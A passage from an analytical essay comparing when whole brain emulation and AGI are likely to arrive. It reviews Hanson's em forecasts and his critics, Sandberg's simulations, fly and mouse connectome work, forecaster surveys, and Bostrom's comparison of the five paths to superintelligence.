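Hanson replies that a million ems at that speed would cost as much as a trillion at human speed, and the em economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could spend so much on one project. Other fields could use fast researchers too, which would raise the general rate of innovation and leave *r* little changed. He thinks people exaggerate the differences between researchers because they identify the stars only after the discoveries are made. Extra researchers also bring diminishing returns. Where economists have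 measured the effect, progress seems to grow more like the square root of the number of researchers, and countries that spend more on formal research do not seem to grow much faster.

Diminishing returns help Hanson's case much less than the amount of labour the project would need. Even with the square-root rule applied to the whole hundred-billion-fold increase, research would go about 316,000 times faster, so three centuries of work would take a little over eight hours. Diminishing returns alone therefore give almost exactly the result that Hanson set out to refute. The labour requirement is a bigger obstacle, because a trillion workers is roughly 125 times the world's present population. An em economy that began with as much labour as the world has today would need about seven doublings to reach that size, even if it then put everyone to work on AI.

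But the objection holds with far fewer than a trillion workers. Under the square-root rule, *r* = 20 requires AI research to increase its share of all researchers about 400-fold. Starting from a thousand people, that means 400,000, which a large economy could easily afford if the expected return were high enough. Hanson can rule this out only with his further claim that most useful innovation comes from outside formal research. That may be true of the economy as a whole, where firms improve products by making and selling them, but it is less convincing for AI, where dedicated research and engineering teams have produced many of the largest recent advances.

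### Objections from Alexander, Chace and Sandberg

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), recommends *The Age of Em* but rejects its claim that brain emulation will come before AI. He complains that Hanson holds the two technologies to different standards of evidence. Hanson sets aside published surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, who generally expected human-level AI in less than fifty years, and prefers what experts told him informally. Alexander found no sign that Hanson had asked any neuroscientists about emulation, and Hanson's estimate that it will take about a century rests on a few articles by enthusiasts.

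According to a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, Hanson asks experts about the past to get an outside view, a forecast based on what has already happened rather than how people imagine the future. That is a reasonable defence of his question, since researchers know more about the last twenty years of their field than about the next fifty. But it doesn't explain why he never asked a similar question of people who scan brains and model cells.

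Alexander also doubts the claim that extra funding produces little extra progress. He checked the study Hanson cites and found that it covered government-funded research on crops, so its results may have little bearing on private spending on AI.

Alexander's other main objection comes from the history of engineering. People built cars by working out the physics of engines, not by copying muscles, and the Wright brothers' first aeroplane did not flap its wings. Hanson's porting argument partly answers this, because emulation is meant to work without the understanding that engineers lacked. But porting still requires an accurate copy, and Alexander points out that researchers had not managed to make one of a nematode, a tiny worm with very few neurons. He considers this the easiest test of emulation, and in 2016 the leading project attempting it, OpenWorm, was reluctant to claim much resemblance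 to the living animal. The worm is better evidence than the aeroplane because Hanson's argument depends on making an accurate copy.

Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias in *Alexander on Age of Em*, but he mostly discussed whether an em civilisation would be worth having. He called the scenario's likelihood an auxiliary topic and claimed less expertise on it than on the scenario's consequences. That is consistent with treating the book as a conditional forecast, but it leaves Alexander's argument about which technology would come first unanswered.

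The writer Calum Chace called it dogmatic to insist that AI would produce little of interest before uploading arrived. In *Chace on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that thinking one is more likely to come first is no more dogmatic than thinking the other is. This rebuts the charge of dogmatism but adds no evidence that uploading will come first.

Chace also expected engineers to produce a series of rough approximations to a person before a perfect copy. Hanson agrees but thinks they would have little economic effect. He argues that a person on recreational drugs is a very good emulation of the same person sober, but is worth much less in most jobs. In his account, the em era starts only when ems are cheaper than people for most work. This is a good answer to when ems would replace workers, but AI researchers might still learn something useful from rough emulations, which would raise *r* before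 the em era started.

Anders Sandberg is more sympathetic to emulation. His *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* says that there are strong arguments for its plausibility but that Hanson spends too little effort on them, so the book risks seeming to assume something outrageous and work out the consequences. Hanson's reply to Alexander, that he claims expertise mainly about the consequences, also applies to this criticism. Sandberg adds that the em era may not last long in real time before it turns into something far more radical. Hanson also expects the era to last only a year or two. They disagree about whether that is short, given that the ems living through it would experience many centuries.

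### What Hanson's probabilities measure

Hanson has attached several numbers to his forecast, and none of them is the probability that emulation comes before AI.

| Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Much less than 1 in 1,000 | *The Age of Em* | The chance that the exact scenario happens just as the book describes it |
| At least 30% | *The Age of Em* | The share of future situations that the analysis usefully informs, if its key assumptions hold |
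| At least 5% or 10% | *The Age of Em* | The same share, without assuming anything |
| 80% | Blog post, about 2019 | The chance that the book is a useful guide to a period soon after ems become cheap |

In the passage that Sandberg quotes, Hanson puts the chance that his scenario is right in every detail at well below one in a thousand. Any forecast with hundreds of details would have a tiny chance of getting them all right. He adds that the analysis should also help with a large number of similar futures, and the 30% refers to those. A review on the blog Computational Complexity misreads the one-in-a-thousand figure as his odds for an em world of any kind.

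Sandberg and Alexander both quote the unconditional figure as at least 10%, while Hanson later quotes his own book as giving at least 5%. Alexander's review appeared four days before the hardback, so he may have read an advance copy, and Hanson published a revised edition in 2018. Either could explain the difference. If the book were useful only when its key assumptions held, the two figures would suggest a chance of between one in six and one in three that those assumptions hold. This range is rough at best, because Hanson gives minimums.

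The 80% comes from a later post on Overcoming Bias. A reader's comment there asked what had happened "in the last three years" to move Hanson from 5% to 80%, which suggests a date of 2019 if the three years are counted from the book. In Hanson's proposed bet, economic doublings are counted from when an em costs no more than the median human worker. He would win if, within a set number of doublings, ems earned more than an agreed share of world income and the book was a useful guide to that period. He suggested a limit of fewer than ten doublings, and said the book would still be fairly relevant if ems earned only 10% of world income. He was willing to bet at even odds.

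This claim no longer requires emulation to come first. In the post, Hanson expects ordinary software to take over mental work gradually, perhaps most of it, before ems exist. Ems would then take back many of the jobs people had lost to computers, because they would combine the brain's abilities with cheap, fast hardware. He thinks evolution has integrated the brain's software unusually well, while programmers build theirs from separate modules that are quicker to write but decay faster. He therefore expects artificial software to take a very long time to match brains at what they do best.

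Hanson's forecast does require AI to leave plenty of work undone when ems arrive. He considers it "pretty crazy" to expect one team to find a few key insights and quickly build a system that does nearly all mental work better than anything else. But AI could also reach that level through rapid progress by many teams working along similar lines. If it did so before ems were cheap, there might be few jobs for ems to take back. The increase from 5% to 80% thus reflects a different claim as well as greater confidence, and is not new evidence that emulation was catching up with AI.

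### Hanson's forecast since large language models

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, Hanson still put AI at least a century away, and perhaps several centuries. He also doubted it would arrive with little warning. Large language models soon gave him a reason to reconsider.

Recent AI demonstrations changed Robin Hanson's mind less than they changed many other people's. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he gives 2150 as his median date for AI that matches or exceeds most humans in every intellectual domain, and he is "pretty sure" that it won't come within thirty years. The article probably dates from 2022 or 2023, since it treats the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E as current news. Hanson recalls leaving graduate school for Silicon Valley in the 1980s because AI demonstrations had convinced him that human-level machines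 were near. He says that similar demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950, and that people are bad at judging how far there is still to go.

The 2150 date covers brain emulations ("ems") as well as other AI, so it is later than the "perhaps a century" he gave for ems in 2016. Hanson also sounds less certain about the order. He now guesses that emulation is only "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first. In the earlier blog post, he expected ems to come first even if they took many centuries.

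Other researchers expect AI much sooner. Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in October 2023, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. That standard is more demanding than Hanson's, yet the date is a century earlier. The date was 13 years later in a similar 2022 survey, so these forecasts are not very stable either.

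At Hanson's estimated past rate of 5–10% every twenty years, between 2012 and 2026 AI should have covered only another 3.5–7% of the distance. That is very hard to believe for language. In 2014 Peter Norvig, then one of Google's leading AI researchers, told Hanson that computers still had far to go in answering deeper questions. People now use language models for that every day. The most impressive demonstration that Hanson saw in 2012 was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges found 27% of its sentences true and 8% relevant to what mattered in the video. General-purpose AI systems now do this far better. The estimate for robotic grasping has probably aged better, since machines still handle objects much less reliably than they handle text. But progress across AI has not kept to the steady pace that Hanson projected.

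Hanson also compares what the world pays for AI with what it pays human workers, a measure less affected by impressive demonstrations. He argues that AI's share has long been very low and has risen very slowly. Income is a useful check on whether a system can do real jobs, but it lags behind capability because firms need time to reorganise around a new technology. A low share can also grow quickly. If AI earned 0.1% of world income and its share doubled every year, it would pass half in nine years.

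Brain emulation has not sped up to match AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts human brain emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest, with essentially no overlap with the dates forecasters give for AGI. If that is right, no steps will remain on Hanson's ladder when the first ems arrive, and the ten doublings he set aside for them will not happen.

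## Estimated arrival dates for brain emulation and AI

Forecasters usually estimate when brain emulation will arrive by identifying the technologies it needs and predicting when the last of them will be ready. For AGI, they mostly estimate a date for the finished system directly. Both kinds of date are very uncertain, so the useful question is how likely emulation is to come first.

### How the parts determine the date

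To the scans, cell models and cheap computers on Hanson's list, forecasters can add the work of turning the scans into a *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which. The scans have to show every synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, and the cell models have to include how these connections change with experience. The arrival date is then the latest of the four:

*T* = max(*T*_scanning, *T*_wiring, *T*_models, *T*_computing).

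Needing all four parts can delay brain emulation more than people expect. If each part independently has an 80% chance of being ready by 2050, the chance that all four are ready by then is 0.8⁴, or 41%. With eight parts it would be 17%. Progress on one part helps with others, as when better scans speed up neuroscience, so the true chance would be somewhat higher, though no higher than the chance for the least likely part.

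Alstott (2014) argues in *Will We Hit a Wall?* that most forecasts consider only a fraction of the technologies emulation depends on. A slow technology missing from the list can delay emulation even when all the listed ones look on schedule. Alstott thinks forecasters can find such bottlenecks even with noisy forecasts, which is plausible because identifying the slowest technology takes less precision than predicting when it will arrive. Adding a technology to the list can make the estimated date later but not earlier.

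The four parts above omit a simulated body and environment, which Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) include in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*. They still considered emulation by 2063 the most likely outcome. One of their two largest uncertainties was whether engineers could develop tiny probes to collect data from neurons inside a living brain, and recording from living brains is still among the hardest problems.

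### Sandberg's simulated futures

The most explicit attempt to combine the parts is a Monte Carlo model, which draws its uncertain inputs at random many times and counts the outcomes. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 possible futures from these inputs:

| Input | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Detail needed | Probably a detailed electrical model of each neuron, but possibly coarser or finer |
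| Computing budget | $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely |
| Price of computing | Past trends continue but eventually flatten |
| Start of large-scale scanning research | Some time in the next 30 years |
| Time to develop scanning | About 10 years from that start, with a standard deviation of 10 |
| Time to develop the neuroscience | Counted from the same start, with a standard deviation of 30 years |

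In half of the futures where brain emulation ever arrives, it arrives by 2064. It arrives by 2053 in a quarter of them, by 2080 in three-quarters, and by 2040 in only 2.4%.

That estimate counts only the futures in which emulation ever arrives. In 20% of the futures, computing stops improving before it is good enough. Including those moves the date by which half of all futures contain an emulation to the early 2070s. Sandberg also assumes that scientists can in principle turn a scan into a working model, and none of the dates hold if they can't.

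Sandberg then tried an older set of computing prices. The median arrival date among futures that reached emulation moved earlier, to 2059, but 51% of futures never reached it, so there was no longer a date by which emulation had even odds of arriving. Comparing only the two medians would make the older data look more favourable to emulation.

Some later accounts omit the condition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes a 50% chance of emulation by 2064 to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, but the number comes from the 2014 model, which Sandberg describes as largely a combination of his own guesses.

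His arrival date is also earlier than the date when emulations would start to compete with human workers, which he expects at a price of roughly a million dollars each. Computing arrives last in 56% of his futures, and in those a million dollars buys at most one emulation, sometimes only a thousandth of one. Neuroscience arrives last in 35% and scanning in 8%. With the older prices, neuroscience arrives last most often, in 51% of futures, and research since 2014 suggests that this is more accurate.

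### What the worm, fly and mouse show

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines an emulation as a model that behaves like the original for the same internal reasons, and a simulation as one that only reproduces the behaviour. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary would probably make up a childhood memory if asked about one that isn't in the diary, while an emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. The report counts a model as covering a whole brain only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons.

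No one has faithfully emulated any animal by this standard, including the worm *C. elegans*, whose 300 or so neurons researchers mapped in 1986. The map alone was not enough to emulate the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Randi's group stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that the wiring didn't predict, because the worm's neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside synapses. The best recent model, BAAIWorm, combines basic sensing with realistic zigzag crawling, a small part of what a worm does.

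Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, explains why the worm may not be the easiest test of emulation, although Scott Alexander treated it that way. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, which makes its neurons very hard to track, and nobody has recorded more than about half of them at once. Researchers have recorded from far more neurons in young zebrafish. This is a decent reply to the claim that failure with 300 neurons rules out success with millions, but the worm still shows that a complete wiring map can leave out much of what matters.

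Work on the fruit fly has gone better, and there are now two complete maps of adult fly brains. The female map has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, according to *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026). The finished male map, released in September 2026, covers over 166,000 neurons, according to ilsoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM*. The male map also includes the nerve cord, which carries commands to the body.

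In 2024 Philip Shiu's group used the female map to build a model of the whole fly brain. As Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of the cells. The group therefore gave every neuron the same properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that start feeding, much as in a real fly. That such a crude model worked at all is good evidence that wiring determines a lot in a fly. However, Schons points out that most of the virtual brain stayed silent and that the model didn't fly, court or learn.

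In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems, where Shiu is a senior scientist, said it had connected this kind of model to a virtual body and produced several behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon had published the brain model but not the link to the body, which was the new part. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the behaviour comes from the brain model and how much from the software that turns its output into movement. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* adds that Eon took the body from an existing simulator, NeuroMechFly.

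The male map prompted many demonstrations in September in which virtual flies played video games. Mineault looked for the code and found that most of the demonstrations lacked a full loop from sensing to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had practised on a single track and made little use of what it saw. Mineault considers a working loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

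The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the whole, and researchers are still checking it for errors. Eon nonetheless plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Schons describes an American government programme that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Eon's deadline therefore falls years before the complete map that its method requires, unless somebody produces one much faster.

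The only human-scale simulation so far is a feasibility test. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). The model simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of real-time speed. The researchers had to guess its wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells, and they gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses. The test provided useful evidence about computing but almost none about whether the model would think.

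### Mapping is getting ahead of recording

Researchers make connectomes from dead tissue, which they can slice and photograph for as long as they like, but to learn what neurons do, they have to record from a living brain, which moves, heals badly and blocks light. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording neurons to remain harder than mapping their connections.

According to Schons, microscopes can now follow about a million neurons at 20 readings a second each, or 20 million readings a second in total. Recording a whole mouse brain at 200 readings a second per neuron would require 14 billion readings a second, 700 times the current total. A human brain would require 17.2 trillion, 860,000 times the current total.

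The obvious way around this is to learn from small animals how to predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape and chemistry, then apply those rules to mammals. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly neglected. If it works, the poor prospects for recording neural activity matter much less, but if it doesn't, even many cheap brain maps will not produce an emulation.

A method that succeeds in flies may also fail in mice. Mineault notes that fly brains vary little between individuals and that wiring drives much of fly behavior, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex.

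### The missing rules of learning

A brain changes while it works. Neurons respond to signals within milliseconds, and scientists understand this process fairly well. Synapses also strengthen and weaken over seconds, minutes and hours, and over days and weeks some disappear while new ones grow. Scientists know less about the rules behind slower changes.

Part of the obstacle is measurement. Methods that show every synapse destroy the tissue, so nobody can map a brain, let the animal learn something and map the same brain again. Laboratory experiments on small groups of neurons have produced rules for particular patterns of stimulation, but it isn't clear that those rules hold in a living animal.

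Most current models therefore keep the connections fixed or train them artificially. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network*, for example, kept the fly's pattern of connections and trained one number for each connection so that the network could do sums such as 38 + 45. The result tells us something about what fly wiring can support, but it doesn't show how flies learn.

A model that only has to behave like a brain for a few seconds can omit most of the slower rules. Hanson's ems need those rules because a worker has to remember instructions from earlier in the day. A forecast of "human brain emulation" may refer to either kind, and the kind that can do useful work could arrive decades after the other.

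### Costs and dates in 2026

Mapping brains has become much cheaper. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent work on young zebrafish costs roughly $100 per neuron. Mammals are harder because their neurons are larger and more branched, and checking a single mouse neuron by hand can take 40 hours. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that human checking for a full mouse map would cost $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks $100 million and five years might be enough for the whole map, although elsewhere in the same essay he puts the cost of the first one in the low hundreds of millions. Much of the saving would come from PATHFINDER, a Google program that cuts human checking about eightyfold.

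Computing now looks like less of an obstacle than it did in Sandberg's model. Schons estimates that a simple human-scale brain model would need about 20,000 GPUs, which would spend most of their time moving data. That is expensive, but large data centres already have that many. The field lacks data for setting the neurons' properties.

Schons led the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, and his estimates are the most detailed recent ones:

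| Emulation | Date | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fly or young fish | Within 3 to 8 years | $100 million |
| Mouse | 2030s | $1 billion |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars |

Schons describes the budgets and dates for mice and humans as optimistic, and they depend on emulations of smaller animals working first. The mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50, which would move the human date to the late 2060s or the 2090s. His estimate of the late 2040s is therefore better read as an early date than as a median, and it doesn't conflict with Sandberg's estimate of 2064. Schons also expects the first human emulation to be a generic brain built from many people's data, without any one person's memories, so it would not be a whole brain emulation in the sense of a copy of a particular brain.

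Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Because the field is so small, a large, well-funded programme might bring these dates forward by years, though it would first have to train people to run it.

### What would change if AGI came first

AGI could speed emulation up enormously by checking wiring maps, designing experiments and writing better models. It couldn't skip the laboratory work, which has a fairly hard minimum length:

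| Step | Rough duration with AGI's help |
|---|---|
| Growing neurons and measuring how they change | 3–12 months |
| Scanning a mouse, running the model and checking its behaviour | 2–4 months |
| Preparing and scanning a human brain | 2–4 months |

These steps mostly have to happen in order, because nobody would want to destroy a human brain before testing on a mouse whether the scan captures the right information. The low figures add up to seven months and the high ones to twenty. Even seven months assumes very large spending and almost no failed attempts, so at least about a year is a more reasonable expectation. This is a guess about the limits of a technology that doesn't exist, and a new scanning method could shorten the process. But it suggests that if AGI comes first, it will exist for a year or more before ems do.

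### When forecasters expect AGI

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI: AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expects this in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of past predictions, expects it in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree by then that AGI exists.

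Forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus are much earlier. In July 2026, the forecast for "weakly general AI" was August 2028, and about 1,900 forecasters put the first general AI system, which has to pass a harder set of tests, in October 2032. To count as general AI, a single system must pass a long conversational Turing test, do well on tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a model car from instructions. A system could pass these tests and still be worse than a good lawyer or accountant at their work, so some of the difference from the institute's dates comes from the definitions. The groups of forecasters also differ, and it's hard to tell which difference matters more.

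The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, relies more on trends. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four to four and a half months. To get a date for AGI from this rate, a forecaster must also decide how long the tasks have to be and whether completing them is enough for AGI.

Few forecasters have directly addressed whether brain emulation or AI will come first. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, come close with a survey of 67 people about computers capable of subjective experience. Participants thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of system to be capable of subjective experience in principle, but expected machine learning to produce the first such computer. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who already consider the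 subject important.

### The chance that emulation comes first

A median of 2064 for emulation and 2047 for AI doesn't mean that AI will come first. Either date could be wrong by decades. If the two dates are independent, the chance that emulation (*B*) arrives before AI (*A*) is

P(*B* before *A*) = ∫ *f*_B(*t*) *S*_A(*t*) d*t*.

Here *f*_B(*t*) is the probability density for emulation arriving at time *t*, and *S*_A(*t*) is the chance that AI hasn't arrived by then. The integral adds up their product over all possible dates.

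For illustration, if AI's arrival date is normally distributed around 2047 with a standard deviation of 20 years, and emulation's around 2064 with a standard deviation of 25 years, emulation has about a 30% chance of arriving first. The 2047 date comes from the superforecasters and the 2064 date from Sandberg, but the standard deviations are invented. The 30% is a sum over all years. For example, emulation has about a 1.4% chance of arriving in 2050, and there is a 44% chance that AI hasn't arrived by then, so 2050 contributes 0.6 percentage points.

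There is a shortcut for normal distributions. The gap between the dates, *B* − *A*, is also normal, with a mean of 17 years and a variance of

20² + 25² − 2ρ(20)(25),

where ρ is the correlation between the dates. With ρ = 0 the standard deviation is 32 years, and the chance of a gap below zero is 30%. With ρ = 0.8 the standard deviation falls to 15 years and the chance to 13%. When the same things delay or speed up both technologies, emulation is less likely to make up the 17 years.

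| Assumptions | Independent dates | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 30% | 13% |
| Both spreads halved | 14% | 1% |
| Emulation centred on 2050 | 46% | 42% |
| AI centred on 2033, with a spread of 8 years | 12% | 5% |

The spreads of the estimated arrival dates matter about as much as the medians, but they have the least evidence behind them. Someone who is very unsure when either technology will arrive should give emulation a better chance of coming first than someone who accepts the same medians with confidence.

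Normal distributions also give some probability to dates that have already passed. Removing those dates leaves the 30% almost unchanged and lowers the 13% to about 11%. The change is larger in the last row of the table, where the 12% falls to about 7%.

The 30% estimate also depends on the shape of the distribution for emulation. The normal curve gives a 17% chance of arrival by 2040, compared with 2.4% in Sandberg's model. Replacing the normal curve with one drawn through his published percentiles lowers the estimate to roughly 23%.

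Including the chance that a technology never arrives raises the probability that emulation comes first. Suppose AI and emulation each have an 80% chance of ever arriving, which is roughly the institute's figure for AGI before 2100 and the share of successful futures in Sandberg's model. Emulation comes first if both arrive and emulation is earlier (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.30 = 19%), or if only emulation arrives (0.8 × 0.2 = 16%). The total is 35%, up from 30% when both are assumed to arrive.

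The correlation is the hardest number to justify. It is probably above zero, because both technologies use computers and AI already helps trace neurons. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that progress and stagnation in deep learning may not affect emulation symmetrically. Schons also doubts that gains from AI will multiply through dozens of steps that depend on slow work with tissue. A correlation of 0.8 therefore looks high for the years before AGI.

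AGI's help with emulation shouldn't count towards that correlation. If AGI arrives in 2040 and emulation follows in 2041 instead of 2064, the two dates end up close together, and over many such futures they would be strongly correlated. But AGI has already come first in each of these futures, so its help doesn't change the order, and the chance that emulation comes first stays at 30%.

The chance that emulation comes first can't exceed the chance that it arrives by 2040 plus the chance that AI hasn't arrived by then, because emulation can come first only if at least one of these happens. This limit holds however the two arrival dates are correlated. Someone who accepts Sandberg's 2.4% for emulation by 2040, and who is 90% confident of AI by then, can give emulation at most a 12.4% chance of arriving first.

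## Nick Bostrom's comparison of paths and the effect of one on another

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) compares five paths to minds far more capable than today's humans: AI, brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. He then asks how progress on one path would affect the others. For example, money spent on brain emulation may speed up a different technology more than emulation itself.

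### How Bostrom ranks the five paths

Bostrom thinks AI will probably lead to superintelligence before the other paths do, though he is very unsure when. Success may depend on an idea that nobody has had yet, so outsiders can't tell how much work remains. In 2014 he thought an ordinary personal computer was probably powerful enough, in principle, to run a program that could keep improving itself. Developers have since made progress very differently, by training large models in data centres.

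Emulation needs steady technical progress but no theoretical breakthrough, so Bostrom saw a strong case that it would eventually work and some chance that it would be the fastest path. But he was confident that it wouldn't arrive within about fifteen years, and recent work on worms, flies and mice gives no reason to think he was wrong.

He expects less from the other three. Biological enhancement should work, but slowly, and brain–computer interfaces look unpromising. Better networks and organisations, which range from the printing press to prediction markets, are already helping people solve problems together. But they don't make any individual cleverer, so he expects them mainly to speed up progress on the other paths. If the internet itself ever became intelligent, it would be because people had kept writing better software for it, which would be a form of the AI path.

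AI researchers disagreed sharply about emulation at the time. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of notes on the same chapter, reports a survey that asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI and allowed more than one choice. Among the most-cited AI authors, 0% chose emulation, compared with 46% of attendees of AGI conferences. The two groups' other answers were very similar.

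### Why biological enhancement is slow

The main form of enhancement that Bostrom considers is embryo selection. A couple using IVF creates several embryos, a laboratory reads their DNA, and the couple implants the one with the highest predicted intelligence. He gives these upper limits for the average gain:

| Selection | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
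| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |

The numbers fit a simple formula,

gain = 7.5 × *E*(*n*),

where 7.5 is the standard deviation in IQ points among one couple's embryos, and *E*(*n*) is the number of standard deviations by which the best of *n* random draws beats the average. *E* is 1.54 for ten embryos and 2.51 for a hundred, so ninety extra embryos add only about seven points. The formula also assumes that scientists know all the common genetic variants with a simple additive effect on intelligence. With less complete knowledge, the gains are smaller.

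Selecting embryos over several generations would have a much larger effect than selecting once, but each generation normally takes 20 to 30 years. Bostrom describes a possible shortcut in which scientists turn stem cells from the chosen embryos into sperm and eggs, combine them into new embryos and select again. At six months a round, ten rounds would take five years. One expert he quotes thought this might be 10 or even 50 years away in humans.

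Bostrom allows five to ten years to collect the genetic data for embryo selection, ten for the practice to spread, and 20 to 25 for the children to become productive adults. The total is 35 to 45 years, which gives a date between 2049 and 2059 if counted from 2014. Even without the first two delays, a child from an embryo selected in late 2026 would not turn 20 until 2047, which is the superforecasters' median year for AGI and 15 years after the Metaculus date.

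By 2025, a few companies were selling parents predictions of their embryos' intelligence. But an ordinary round of IVF produces fewer than ten embryos, and the predictions capture only part of the genetic variation, so selecting among them adds at most a few IQ points. Embryo selection is unlikely to affect who builds advanced AI unless that AI isn't built until the second half of the century.

If enhancement did work sooner, it would also speed up AI, because smarter scientists would make faster progress in computing. Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, accepts this but still finds enhancement perhaps the most attractive path. He wants more competent people in charge when the machines arrive, even if they arrive somewhat earlier, though he doesn't expect enhanced people to keep up with them.

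Brain–computer interfaces could help people who are already adults, with no need to wait for a new generation, but Bostrom doubts that they would make healthy people much cleverer. Brain surgery can cause infection and bleeding. The eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits a second, and a faster connection wouldn't help much because people are limited mainly by how fast they can make sense of information. Sending thoughts directly between brains would be even harder, because each brain represents ideas in its own way. Anyone who could build software to translate between them would probably know enough to build neuromorphic AI. Implant trials in the mid-2020s concentrated on medical uses, such as letting paralysed people control a computer, roughly as he expected.

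### How work on emulation could lead to neuromorphic AI

Bostrom thinks AI would probably beat emulation even if emulation research went well, because that research would also help AI developers. To check their methods, emulation researchers build models of small parts of the brain long before they can model all of it. One of these models might show how a brain circuit stores a memory or learns from a few examples. An AI developer could copy that mechanism into software, use ordinary machine learning for everything else, and train the combination. If a few such mechanisms are enough, neuromorphic AI would arrive before researchers can emulate the whole brain.

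Bostrom defines technology coupling fairly strictly. Work on one technology must have a robust tendency to produce the other, either because the other is a necessary precursor or because it is an obvious next step. He admits that the strength of the link between emulation and neuromorphic AI is debatable. If researchers copied a brain without learning how it produces thought, as Hanson thinks they could, AI developers would have little to borrow. Bostrom doubts this would happen, because the project would produce so much data and so many improved models of brain circuits.

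In *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, an online discussion of a 2011 workshop on these questions, a commenter reasonably objects that having models of neurons doesn't put anyone close to neuromorphic AI, just as having transistors doesn't put anyone close to ordinary AI. Another replies that evolution has already adapted neurons for intelligence, and that the brain is a working example of how to connect them. Researchers could also simulate its simpler parts first. However, they have a complete map of the fly's wiring and still can't explain how it learns, which gives the objection some support.

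The coupling matters because Bostrom considers neuromorphic AI probably the most dangerous of the three technologies. Its developers could build it from copied parts they didn't understand, and unlike an emulation, it wouldn't have human motives by default. A funder who wants emulation first, with ordinary AI as second best, could therefore end up with neuromorphic AI instead.

### Whether promoting emulation is wise

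Bostrom is unsure how much safer the world would be even if a push for emulation succeeded. People have long experience of what human minds can do, but not of how a mind would behave after being altered to make it more intelligent. A crude emulation might not inherit the motives of the person it was copied from, and even an accurate one could inherit bad motives. He also sees no clear reason why emulation should lead to superintelligence more slowly than AI would.

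Even if emulation came first, the world would have to survive both its arrival and the later arrival of AI, because software free of the brain's design can eventually become more powerful. The second transition might be safer with emulations in charge. If careful emulations ran 100,000 times as fast as people and were six months ahead of their rivals, they would have 50,000 years to work out how to make AI safe. In the discussion of the 2011 workshop, a commenter points out that fast emulations could also spend that time building dangerous AI. The extra time helps only if the people who care about safety control enough of the hardware.

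Some invented probabilities show how these considerations combine. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 50% if ordinary AI comes first and 40% if neuromorphic AI does. If emulation comes first, suppose the world has a 90% chance of surviving its arrival and then a 70% chance of surviving the later arrival of AI, which gives 63% overall. The last three columns show how likely each technology is to come first without a push and with two possible pushes for emulation:

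| First to arrive | Good outcome | No push | Push A | Push B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | 50% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Neuromorphic AI | 40% | 15% | 25% | 30% |
| Emulation | 63% | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| **Overall chance of a good outcome** | | **49.2%** | **49.5%** | **48.3%** |

Push A triples the chance that emulation comes first but barely raises the chance of a good outcome. Push B doubles emulation's chance but makes a good outcome less likely, because it helps neuromorphic AI even more.

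Both pushes take 20 percentage points from ordinary AI and divide them between the other two. The push is worthwhile only if emulation's share of those points is greater than

(*S* − *N*)/(*W* − *N*) = (0.50 − 0.40)/(0.63 − 0.40) = 43%,

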